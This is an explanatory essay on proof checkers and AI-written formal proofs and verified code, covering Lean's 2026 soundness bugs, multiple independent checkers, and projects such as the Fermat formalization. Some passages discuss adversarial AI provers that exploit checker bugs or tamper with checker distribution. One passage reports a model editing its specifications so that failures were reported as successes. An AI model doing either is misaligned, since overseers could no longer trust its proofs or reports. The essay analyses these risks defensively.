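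Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust programs, normally rely on an automatic solver called Z3 rather than a small kernel that checks proofs. The programmer writes the code, its specification and some hints, and the tool turns these into many logical formulas that together imply that the code meets the specification. Z3 looks for a counterexample to each formula. If it reports that there are none, the tool accepts the program.

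Dafny is convenient because its solver, Z3, handles many steps that a Lean user would otherwise have to prove. But its trusted base includes both the translation into formulas and the solver, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long. Lean's developers call this trusted base vast. They also say that Z3's proofs were too brittle for verifying whole programs, because minor edits to the code broke them. They are promoting a rival system, but Leonardo de Moura, who started Lean, also created Z3.

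De Bruijn discussed a similar case, in which a computer search finds 24,103 solutions to a combinatorial problem. He denied that this output proves there are 24,103. At most, there is a proof that the answer is right if an ideal machine running the program would give it. But he thought one could often refine the search program to write out an ordinary proof, which a checker could go through. People might never read this proof, but they could inspect any part of it.

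Some solvers now produce certificates that a simple program can check. Suppose a solver reports that no choice of true or false for a and b satisfies all four of the conditions "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". Its certificate can be very short. The first two conditions together force a to be true, and the last two force it to be false. The checker only has to confirm these two deductions and the contradiction between them. For a problem with a million conditions, the certificate may be enormous, but each step is still simple, and the checker needs none of the clever methods the solver used to find it.

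Lean's grind borrows techniques from solvers of this type and turns the result into an ordinary proof term. Until recently, this approach was slow. Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built in Lean, used to run about three times slower than Dafny. After its developers moved it to a new framework, it was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks in preliminary results from June 2026. The figures come from Lean's own developers, but they suggest that requiring a small kernel to check proofs no longer has to make verification much slower.

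### Earlier cases of an untrusted author

A certifying algorithm returns evidence along with its answer. For example, one that computes the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 returns 21 together with the equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. You can check that 21 divides both numbers. The equation shows that no larger number does, because anything that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide 21. An answer that passes these checks is right even if the program has bugs or its author is dishonest.

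Necula's proof-carrying code applies the same principle to software from an untrusted producer. The customer's safety policy might be that a program may only read memory allotted to it. The customer's tool reads the program and generates a formula that, if true, means the program follows the policy. A small checker then confirms that the producer's proof establishes this formula. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula usually changes and the checker rejects the proof. If the checker still accepts the proof, the altered program also satisfies the policy. Once the proof is accepted, the customer can run the program without checking every memory access, which would slow it down.

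The proof checker in this scheme is short, but the trusted base also includes the tool that generates the formula, which must handle every instruction the program might use. A mistake in that tool could make the checker accept a valid proof of the wrong formula.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the scheme to hardware, with chips that run code only if it comes with a proof. They acknowledge that security would then depend on the hardware that checks the proofs, and they list tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

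### Whether a few hundred lines are enough

Tegmark and Omohundro cite the 300-line Python program for Metamath as an example of a small checker. They argue that even the most powerful AI cannot fake safety by proving a false theorem. A few hundred lines are enough for the check itself, and a shorter checker should have fewer bugs. Wiedijk, in *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, puts production software at about two bugs per thousand lines, and software for NASA's space missions at about 0.1. At those rates, a 300-line checker would have 0.03 to 0.6 bugs on average, and a 5,000-line checker would have 0.5 to 10. Many of these bugs would only make the checker crash or reject good proofs, but an AI system under pressure to get proofs accepted might find one that lets a false proof through.

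However, the 300 lines depend on a Python interpreter, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long, and an operating system. Running a second checker, written in another language, on another machine helps, since a false proof would then have to exploit flaws in both.

The Metamath checker is short because it contains almost no logic. It mainly substitutes expressions into statements it already has. The axioms of logic and set theory are in the database it reads, and it treats definitions there as further axioms. A person who wants to know what a Metamath proof establishes has to read these axioms and definitions too, or use another program to check that the definitions are harmless.

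Lean's kernel does more, which makes proofs shorter and the kernel longer. Its developers make up for this partly with independent kernels, since a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one written in Lean itself, which can check all of Lean's mathematics library and runs 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel. Carneiro has also proved parts of Lean4Lean correct in Lean. De Bruijn expected that a checker could justify only fragments of itself, and thought that even this should not reassure anyone much, because we don't believe a storyteller just because he swears his story is true. He preferred support from somebody else, which Lean kernels written in Rust come closer to providing.

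For software, the largest thing that must be trusted beyond the 300 lines is often the link between the program and the statement being proved. Microsoft's engineers have rewritten SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library, in Rust, and a tool called Aeneas translates that code into Lean so that people and AI systems can prove things about it. A Metamath-sized checker could check the resulting proofs if someone translated them into its language, but it would not detect errors in Aeneas's translation of the Rust or show whether the specification described secure encryption.

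## Faults in proof checkers and how they are contained

Even a short checker may contain bugs, and in 2026 people began using strong AI systems to look for them, mainly for soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One soundness bug is enough to make a checker unreliable, because anyone who can prove False, Lean's name for a contradiction, can also prove that any controller is safe.

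In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 search several checkers for proofs of False. It found seven in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, two in the independent Lean checker nanoda, one in Carneiro's Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Stérin cautioned that the Rocq search had better expert hints, so the numbers are a poor guide to which system is safest.

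No one reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous generation of Lean, in its whole release history. But a clean record depends partly on how hard people have looked for bugs. Carneiro argues that ordinary testing is weak against soundness bugs because they tend to come from errors the developer never thought of.

### July and August 2026

Lean's developers fixed at least eight soundness faults between 22 July and 21 August. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had cruder ways to get bad proofs accepted. The fault did not affect Comparator, the tool for checking proofs from dishonest authors.

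The second fault was more serious. The Collatz conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture in Lean. The proof had no declared gaps, and it passed both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it.

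Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained the episode in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. De Moura traced the fault to the kernel's handling of inductive types, which are Lean's general way of defining data such as numbers, lists and trees. The kernel had skipped a check on some types nested inside others. He called this a mistake in the program, not in Lean's theory. Nanoda made that check but left out a different one. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and it had been fixed a week before the Lean report, so a current copy would have rejected the proof.

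Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that models had simply become strong enough to find such bugs. If the model did read the report, a public bug report also gives dishonest authors a hint until every user has updated.

Comparator alone did not stop this fault. Users had no protection if they had not added nanoda to it or if their copy of nanoda was a week old. Lean's developers urged anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update both.

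After July, Lean's developers reviewed the kernel themselves. Lean's notes for 10 August list twelve changes, five of which fix soundness faults. Two of those faults affected Comparator users who ran no outside checker. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more faults, found with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent later built two different exploits from one of these faults. Lean published the fixes on 21 August, with notes on how the outside checkers had performed.

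| Fault in Lean, with date of fix | nanoda | Lean4Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on nested types (28 July) | Made this check, but an old copy lacked another | Had the same fault |
| Stored answers that made later answers depend on the order of questions (21 August) | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Faulty test for whether an expression is a proposition (21 August) | Had the same fault | Believed to be free of it |
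| Overflowing counter in Lean's runtime, the support code under every compiled Lean program (21 August) | Unaffected | Probably exposed, since it runs on the same runtime |

The last row is a fault beneath the kernel. Another was in GMP, the library the kernel uses for arithmetic on very large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 had bugs that could give wrong results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had been using 6.1.2. Lean's developers now require 6.3.0 and have capped the size of the numbers the kernel will compute with.

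In September the security company Trail of Bits showed that Lean 4.33.1 would put its blue check marks beside a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company's report, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), traces this to a function that extracts parts of text strings, and stresses that the kernel's soundness was not at issue. Trail of Bits engineers found the fault while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. It was present in every stable version up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in 4.34. Readers would have less reason to be suspicious of a one-line proof about a water tank than of a one-line proof of Fermat's theorem.

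Lean's developers note that Selsam's three faults need a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. Every proof in guaranteed safe AI comes from such a source, so the faults matter there.

### Whether the kernel is too big

Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, responded to the Collatz episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* on Machine Logic. He said he was not gloating, since people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too and may find a monstrous one tomorrow. He objected to how much Lean's kernel contains. According to a Hacker News discussion of the post, he said that only systems that keep proofs as objects seem to need everything in the kernel.

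HOL Light's kernel can do almost no calculation. Its users build recursive functions and data types from simpler ones outside the kernel, so a mistake there wastes effort but cannot create a false theorem. Lean and Rocq evaluate recursive functions inside the kernel, so their kernels have to generate the rules for every new inductive type and make sure recursion ends.

The 2026 faults support Paulson's view to a fair degree. The Collatz fault was in the code for inductive types, at least four of the twelve August changes concerned the same code, and one of Selsam's faults was exploited through it. Moving that code out of the kernel would have removed much of the problem.

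A smaller kernel would also lengthen the stored proofs, which outsiders need in order to check a theorem for themselves. One commenter proposed starting from a very simple logic and extending the kernel only with pieces already proved correct, which is more practical now that AI has made formal proofs quick to write. A smaller kernel would not fix faults in the runtime or the arithmetic library.

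### What a second checker adds

If two checkers each wrongly accept one flawed proof in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will accept the same flawed proof only one time in a million. Much of the public confidence in very long AI-written proofs depends on this kind of reasoning. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and consisting of about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran it through the checker and declared "full confidence" the next day. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* responds to the worry about bugs by noting that kernels exist in several programming languages and that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

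Suppose that a tenth of each checker's failures come from a fault they share. Both will then accept one flawed proof in 10,000 because of that fault alone. The remaining failures are independent and add only 0.0009 × 0.0009, or less than one in a million. The pair therefore accepts flawed proofs about a hundred times as often as it would if all failures were independent. Adding more checkers with the same fault would not bring the rate below one in 10,000.

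Two faults in the table affected more than one checker. Lean4Lean had the Collatz fault because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that Lean4Lean probably shares the official kernel's bugs and does not count it as a truly independent implementation. Lean's developers describe Nanoda as independent, but it still accepted the bogus proof that exploited the faulty test for propositions.

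Even the corrected figure assumes that flawed proofs turn up at random, as they would from an honest author who makes slips. An author who wants a false proof accepted will search for one, so the risk depends on whether a false proof exists that both checkers accept and whether the author can find it. Even if each checker were right about 999,999 flawed proofs in a million, the author would need only one that both accept. The Collatz proof was such a case, and the two faults it relied on were unrelated.

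A more useful number for this kind of author is the chance that a checker has some fault the author could find. After the summer of 2026, it would be hard to put that chance very low for any Lean checker. If it were one half and the checkers were independent, two checkers would reduce the risk to a quarter, and it would take twenty to reduce it to about one in a million. This somewhat overstates the risk, because the author must also exploit all the faults in a single proof. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, since fooling it took two distinct bugs. That seems right, but the second checker reduces the risk by much less than a factor of 1,000.

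A user could recover some of the lost protection by keeping the choice of checkers secret from the AI system that writes the proof. The system can search for faults in nanoda only if it knows that nanoda will check the proof, and it cannot search a checker written after the proof is finished.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public contest that runs Lean proof checkers on the same tests, had five checkers in February 2026, as Breitner reported on Lean Zulip (2026), Lean's chat forum. By 28 November it had 36 entries, in languages that included Rust, Haskell, Fortran, COBOL and the typesetting language TeX. The fastest checks Lean's mathematics library in about a minute of processor time, compared with 34 minutes for the official kernel, so running several checkers on one proof takes very little computing time.

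Lean Kernel Arena tests each checker on 97 invalid proofs, 150 valid ones and 30 corner cases where either answer is acceptable. It ranks the checkers primarily by how few invalid proofs they accept. In the November standings, 27 of the 36 checkers accepted no invalid proofs, although several of those 27 declined to process some of the tests. The other nine accepted 29 invalid proofs between them.

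Those 29 mistakes average 0.3 per invalid proof, so if they had fallen at random, it would be very unlikely for six checkers to accept the same invalid proof, but six did. At least 16 of the mistakes were on just five tests, all involving nested types. The official kernel's fault in July also involved nested types. Some of the six checkers look like versions of one another, such as nanoclo and its Fortran namesake, so there may be only four separate designs among them. Even so, four designs that make the same mistake are far from independent. Nested types are difficult, and both the people and the AI systems that write checkers seem to get them wrong.

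The figure of 36 is inflated in the same way. Going by the names, seven groups of entries each consist of variants of one program. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, the page for another entry, states explicitly that the entry is not a copy of nanoda. The tests cover kinds of fault that somebody has already thought of, so an entry can pass all 97 and still have a fault of another kind.

Checkers can disagree about valid proofs too. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, with a Lean proof of several hundred thousand lines. De Moura told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that members of the community had run the proof through checkers they built themselves and it passed. The Arena's navier-stokes-euler test apparently comes from this work. Of the 36 entries, 27 accept it, eight decline it or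 run out of time, and Lean4Lean rejects it.

The Arena lists the rejection as Lean4Lean's mistake, one of seven valid proofs that it rejects. That is probably correct, but someone had to decide it, because a disagreement shows only that at least one checker is wrong. Rejecting a valid proof is the harmless kind of error. A user who required all the checkers to agree would have lost some time over a valid proof, whereas the Collatz proof got through because two checkers agreed.

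### Checkers with proofs of their own

Another way to contain faults is to prove that the checker has none. The most complete example is Candle, a copy of HOL Light. Its developers used HOL4, a related proof assistant, to prove that every theorem Candle produces is valid in higher-order logic, the logic that HOL Light uses. The proof covers the machine code that the processor runs, because they built Candle on CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler. Carneiro is aiming for a similar proof for Lean with Lean4Lean.

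Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits what a proof checker's logic can prove about the checker itself, because a consistent formal system with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose someone proved in Lean that Lean's kernel never accepts a proof of False. Leaving aside limits of time and memory, the kernel accepts whatever Lean's logic can prove, so the proof would also show that Lean's logic has no proof of False. Lean would then have proved its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem is possible only if Lean is inconsistent, in which case the proof would be worthless.

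A full soundness proof therefore has to assume more than the logic it certifies. HOL4 and HOL Light use essentially the same logic, so Candle's proof needs the added assumption that there is a universe of sets large enough to interpret that logic. Lean's logic is stronger than HOL Light's, so Lean4Lean would need a correspondingly stronger assumption. Such a proof would not reassure someone who doubted Lean's logic, because they would first have to believe something stronger.

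But few people who worried about Lean in 2026 were worried about its logic. De Moura attributed the Collatz fault to the program, and Selsam's three faults also look like programming mistakes. A narrower claim can be proved, that the program accepts a proof only when Lean's written rules allow it. Gödel's theorem does not prevent this, because the claim does not imply that the rules are consistent. A finished proof of the claim would have exposed the missing check on nested types. Carneiro's proofs covered only parts of Lean4Lean, and the fault came in with the ported code.

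How much of the underlying software the proof covers also matters. A proof about Lean4Lean's source code would not have covered the overflowing counter, which was in the runtime. Candle's proof goes down to machine code and leaves out only the hardware and a few connections to the operating system. But Candle checks proofs in HOL Light's logic, and AI systems now mostly write proofs in Lean.

### When the fault comes to light later

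Mathematicians have some protection even without a second checker. They can store a finished proof and check it again with every later version of every kernel, so a false proof is accepted only until the fault it relies on is fixed. The Collatz "disproof" lasted three days. If someone finds a fault next year, the community can recheck the whole library overnight and see which proofs no longer pass.

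Rechecking a proof with a better checker helps much less if the theorem is about a controller that has been running since the proof first passed, because the controller may have done damage before the better checker rejects the proof. A safety proof therefore needs its extra checkers before deployment, and preferably a waiting period in which others can attack it. After deployment, it needs regular rechecking, and the system needs a way to be switched off if the proof fails.

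Frequent updates also carry a risk, because users who download the newest checkers every day have to trust whoever distributes them. One commenter on Hacker News expected models to try tampering with the checker's distribution far more often than they would find soundness bugs. An AI system that got its own version of nanoda onto a user's machine could have false proofs accepted there without finding a fault in the real one.

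## How AI systems write formal proofs in mathematics

Formal proofs used to be too much work to write. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated in 2005 that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took about a working week. At that rate, the 129 pages of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would take one person about two and a half years. The whole job would take far longer, because the proof builds on decades of research that nobody had formalized either. In August 2026, a team of AI agents formalized a version of the proof, along with the research behind it, in eleven days.

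### Proposing and checking

Most AI provers work in a loop with the proof assistant.

1. The AI system reads the formal statement and searches the library for theorems that might help.
2. It writes a proof, or the next step of one.
3. The proof assistant accepts the attempt or returns an error.
4. The AI system uses the error to revise the attempt, and the loop continues until a proof passes or the budget runs out.

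The second step of the tank certificate shows why the errors are useful. The goal is x + u − d ≤ 9, where the level x is at most 8 and the inflow u is at most 1. A first attempt might apply a library theorem about adding inequalities, which gives x + u ≤ 9. Lean rejects this and displays both the inequality the attempt proves and the one the goal requires. The only difference is the outflow d, so the next attempt adds the fact that subtracting a natural number never gives a larger number, and Lean accepts it.

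Errors in real projects are often more mundane. During the Fermat work, one of Claude's files failed with several "Ambiguous term" errors because two different things in Lean's library share the name Gamma. The fix was to write out the full name of the one the file needed.

Some provers submit one step at a time to a proof assistant and see what remains to be proved after each. Others write the whole proof and then compile it, which needs fewer exchanges with the proof assistant but gives less guidance when something fails.

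Vals AI's *ProofBench* measures how well models do in this loop. Epoch AI describes it as having 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, with formal statements vetted by Lean experts. A model gets up to 40 turns per problem and scores only if Lean accepts its proof. By 29 October 2026 four models had scored 100 per cent, so the benchmark can no longer rank the best models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 56 cents and just under six minutes per problem.

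### Learning from accepted proofs

The loop also produces training data. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of proving a statement on each attempt. In 100 attempts, it has about a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one proof, which the checker can identify without human help. Training on that proof makes the model a little more likely to prove similar statements, which brings slightly harder ones within reach.

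A model that trains on proofs accepted by a checker is mostly protected from learning its own mistakes, as it might if it trained on its own essays. But it could learn to exploit a fault in the checker if it came across one.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof made this method famous in July 2024 by solving three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system for geometry solved a fourth, and the combined score was one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on others, while the contestants had nine hours for all six.

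To train AlphaProof, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million ordinary maths problems into Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove the resulting statements. During the competition it also generated variations on the hard problems and trained on those. Many of the translations were probably wrong, but that did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement that AlphaProof can practise on. A mistranslated safety specification would be a serious problem, because people would rely on it to mean what they intended.

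### From contests to research theorems

AlphaProof was a specialised system, but general-purpose models soon became good at the same work. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, written when Anthropic's Claude Code was new, reports that the tool could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed an expert to act as "project manager" and guide the formalization as a whole.

The Putnam competition gives undergraduates in the United States and Canada six hours to solve 12 problems. At least two AI systems, Axiom Math's AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, wrote Lean proofs for all 12 of the December 2025 problems. AxiomProver finished some of them after the six-hour limit. Numina-Lean-Agent connects a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.5, to Lean and a set of search tools. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11.

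Early in 2026, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 similar tools for Rocq. It first wrote and compiled a whole proof, and went through it step by step only if that failed. Working without internet access, it proved 10 of the 12 problems, using 141 subagents and about 1.9 billion tokens, or about 190 million tokens per problem solved. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 420,000 tokens per ProofBench problem in October. The problems are different, so only part of that gap is due to progress.

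Models may do worse on new theorems than these successes suggest, because they may have seen the proofs in training. On Lean Zulip in February, Snir Broshi raised this doubt about an Opus 4.6 proof in an experiment by Tristan Stérin. Stérin replied that nobody had ever put solutions to the other problems in his experiments on the internet. A recalled proof is still valid, but nobody will have published a proof about a new AI system, so for safety it matters whether models can find proofs they have not seen.

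Lean's developers run a public leaderboard for harder theorems. The problems usually have a known informal proof, and the organiser drops any that a prover called Aristotle can solve with a single query. Contributors write the formal statements, and a problem counts as solved only if Comparator accepts the submission. Code quality doesn't matter.

On 1 June 2026, ByteDance's Seed Prover led Lean's leaderboard with 45 problems solved. By 23 November, Axiom Prover led with 264, and a team called Humanfia had 262. The organisers keep adding problems, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. Axiom Prover's formalized theorems include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, a famous geometry problem that Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl solved only in 2025.

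Humanfia's entry describes its proof of a 2013 theorem of John Pardon about symmetries of three-dimensional spaces. Agents repeatedly split the statement into smaller ones and proved the pieces in parallel. They could not reword a piece once they had chosen its wording, so an agent that got stuck could not quietly make its own task easier. The team used models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and adapted a few files from OpenAI's public collection of proofs. This was safe because the checker also checks borrowed code. The finished proof has 5,271 files and took 43 minutes to check on 16 processors.

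### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles first presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which Wiles repaired about a year later with Richard Taylor's help.

Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London has led a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean since 2024, with funding until September 2029. The first phase aims only to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians knew by the late 1980s.

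In 2026 the Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng tested how much of the theorem Claude could formalize. The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful attempt used Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and Shuze Chen of Columbia University's DAPLab had built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha (DAPLab, 2026). The platform keeps a shared graph of theorem statements that the agents add to.

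1. An agent posts a statement in Lean, with a description in ordinary language so that other agents can find it.
2. Other agents usually check whether the statement is true as written.
3. An agent writes a proof, which may assume other statements in the graph. Lean checks the proof against those statements without needing their proofs.
4. Any assumed statement that has no proof yet becomes a new goal.
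5. When no open goals remain beneath a theorem, the platform marks it as proved.

The work can therefore proceed in any order, and an agent doesn't have to understand the whole project in order to contribute.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the only Lean or mathematics people wrote during the run was the one-line statement of the theorem. They sometimes offered encouragement or commented on priorities, for example asking for the part that relies on a theorem by Barry Mazur to be done soon. The agents built on earlier human work, following Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's published account of Wiles's argument and adapting 106 files from Buzzard's project and a related one.

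The run started on 7 August. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the end of the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. They were bad at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's part, and they finished it that evening. At 10 p.m. on 17 August, the agents proved the last open statement and the platform marked the whole theorem as proved.

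The finished proof has 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of Lean. That is more than five times the size of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The model, an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, wrote about six billion tokens, or around 200,000 per theorem.

#### False statements along the way

The agents checked one another's statements and caught several false ones early. On the ninth day they found that a statement was false as written, corrected it, and finished the branch that depended on it in less than three hours.

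The reviewers also made mistakes. On the last morning, one reviewing agent passed a false lemma, and another found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about. That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent objected to a different lemma that Claude had passed. The lemma concerned maps into a geometric object whose points can be added together. Claude's argument treated two maps as equal because multiplying their results by the same whole number gave the same answer. Different maps can also give the same answer, just as doubling 1 o'clock and doubling 7 o'clock on a 12-hour clock both give 2 o'clock. Claude rechecked its argument, agreed that it was wrong and decided to post a correction.

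These errors could not have made the final theorem false. A sound checker never accepts a proof of a false lemma, so any theorem that relied on one would have remained unproved. The agents would have lost time, perhaps a lot. Checking the statements first was worthwhile because finding a counterexample is much faster than spending a day looking for a proof that doesn't exist.

#### Checking the result

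Lean had checked each proof separately, so the platform's "proved" mark was not a full check. If the proofs of two theorems each assumed the other theorem, Lean would accept both, even though neither theorem had been proved. One agent decided to tell its human colleagues that the theorem was proved on the platform "pending the independent re-check".

The team recompiled all the theorems outside the platform the next morning, and a day later built them as a single Lean project. Building them together rules out circular proofs, because within one project Lean lets a proof use only theorems that Lean has already checked. The build also confirmed that the proof has no gaps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and it derived Mathlib's version of Fermat's Last Theorem from the team's version.

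Two external tools then checked the released files. Comparator confirmed that the statement matched a reference file and rechecked the whole proof with Lean's kernel. Nanoda, modified slightly to run faster, also accepted everything. Lean's developers were still fixing soundness bugs in the kernel that month, so repeating these checks with newer versions would be sensible.

Outsiders can confirm the theorem because the proof is public, but they can't easily confirm Anthropic's account of how independently Claude worked. Buzzard, whose own project now has a finished rival, called the proof an extraordinary achievement and thought it showed that AI-written formalizations are robust enough to build on.

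The proof would be hard for people to use, though. Two weeks later, Anthropic asked Claude to compare it with Buzzard's project, and Claude criticized it bluntly. The files have no comments, about a fifth of the lines are copied from elsewhere in the proof, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Compiling the proof takes nearly six hours on 96 processor cores. Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 required individual repairs to 5,672 of the 29,511 proof files. A safety proof of this size would need similar repairs at each Lean upgrade, and the AI system would have to make them because no person could.

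Smaller formalization projects are becoming cheap. Anthropic reports that researchers with three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's three primes theorem, a well-known result in number theory, using Prove2Me.

### Theorems that were new

A formal proof is more valuable when nobody has already checked the result by other means. During the Fermat run, an unreleased version of Claude improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced the result on 10 August, along with Claude's paper and a Lean formalization. Claude also seems to use partial Lean proofs to test ideas while looking for a result, much as it uses numerical simulations.

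OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. It has passed checkers besides Lean's own, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the official prize problem.

On 6 October OpenAI released *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a collection of 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors. When a manuscript has a Lean proof, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim, but otherwise somebody has to check the whole argument. At a month per manuscript, checking all 722 this way would take one referee about 60 years.

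### Statements that people had already fixed

In the contests, the benchmarks and the Fermat project, people settled the statement to be proved before the AI system started work, and usually made it public. The statement of Fermat's theorem is unusually easy to check because it involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. Anyone who reads a little Lean can check it in a minute.

The agents wrote many of their own definitions, and some are narrower than their names suggest. Their versions of the theorems of Mazur, Ribet and Wiles cover only the cases that the argument needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. This doesn't weaken the result, because none of these definitions appears in the final statement. But the final statement of a safety proof would include such definitions, and one that was too narrow would make the guarantee too narrow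 as well.

The agents could also find out that a lemma was wrong, through a counterexample or repeated failures to prove it. A world model doesn't get tested this way because it is a definition.

One problem on Lean's leaderboard comes closer to what guaranteed safe AI needs. It asks the solver to define the Jacobian of a curve, a geometric object associated with the curve, and to prove several theorems about it. A trivial definition would fail, because one of the theorems states a property that completely determines the Jacobian. Axiom Prover solved the problem, so an untrusted system can safely write a definition when people can list properties that only the right definition has. To check a definition of a real water tank, engineers would have to compare it with measurements.

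Mathematicians also knew that most of these theorems were true, and usually how to prove them. The new results from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that AI systems can increasingly prove theorems without a published proof to follow. But a theorem about a new controller may be false, and if the prover finds neither a proof nor a counterexample, nobody will know whether the controller is unsafe or the proof is just hard to find.

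## How AI systems write proved software

In verified code generation, an AI system writes a program together with a machine-checked proof that the program meets its specification. If the system gets stuck on a proof about a controller it wrote, it can change the controller until a proof goes through, whereas a prover working on somebody else's controller can only keep trying. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, in which an AI system writes a program from a description in ordinary language and nobody proves anything about it.

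### From specification to checked program

The work goes in a loop much like the one for theorems.

1. A person or an AI system writes the specification. It usually has a precondition, which the inputs must satisfy, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy.
2. The AI system writes the program, along with whatever the checking tool needs in order to prove it correct.
3. A script confirms that the AI system has not changed the specification or switched off the checks.
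4. The tool checks the proof. If it fails, the AI system reads the errors and revises the program, the proof or both.

Suppose the water tank's engineers want a program that finds the highest level in a log of readings. In Dafny it could look like this:

```
method Highest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
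{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < i && a[k] == m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

An engineer could write the first four lines. The `requires` line is the precondition that the log has at least one reading. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition that no reading is higher than the result m and some reading equals m. The AI system would write everything between the outer braces, including the three `invariant` lines.

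The program goes through the log and keeps the highest reading so far in m. The invariants are that after i readings, m is at least as high as all of them and equal to one of them. Dafny checks them the way the checker handled the tank's 9-metre ceiling. They hold at the start, when the program has seen one reading and m equals it. Each pass through the loop preserves them, because m changes only when the next reading is higher. When the loop ends, i equals the length of the log, so the invariants about m become the postcondition. Without the invariants, Dafny would reject the program even though it is correct.

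The second `ensures` line is easy to forget. Without it, a program that returned the highest reading plus 10 m would also pass. Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of their successful programs by hand and found that roughly 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that a language model had translated badly from another language. The specification of `Highest` also sets no limit on running time, so a program that compared every reading with every other one would pass, even though it would need about 100 million comparisons for a log of 10,000 readings.

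The script that guards the specification is necessary because models do tamper with the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 often edited parts of the file it was supposed to leave alone, for instance by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits caused failures to be reported as successes, until the researchers added a check that restored the original text.

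### Success rates in 2025

Bursuc and colleagues collected 12,504 specifications, 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. They ran nine general-purpose models on the specifications that passed their quality checks, allowing five attempts on most tasks. At least one model solved 82 per cent of the Dafny tasks, 44 per cent of the Verus tasks and 27 per cent of the main set in Lean. The best single model in each language solved 68, 31 and 18 per cent.

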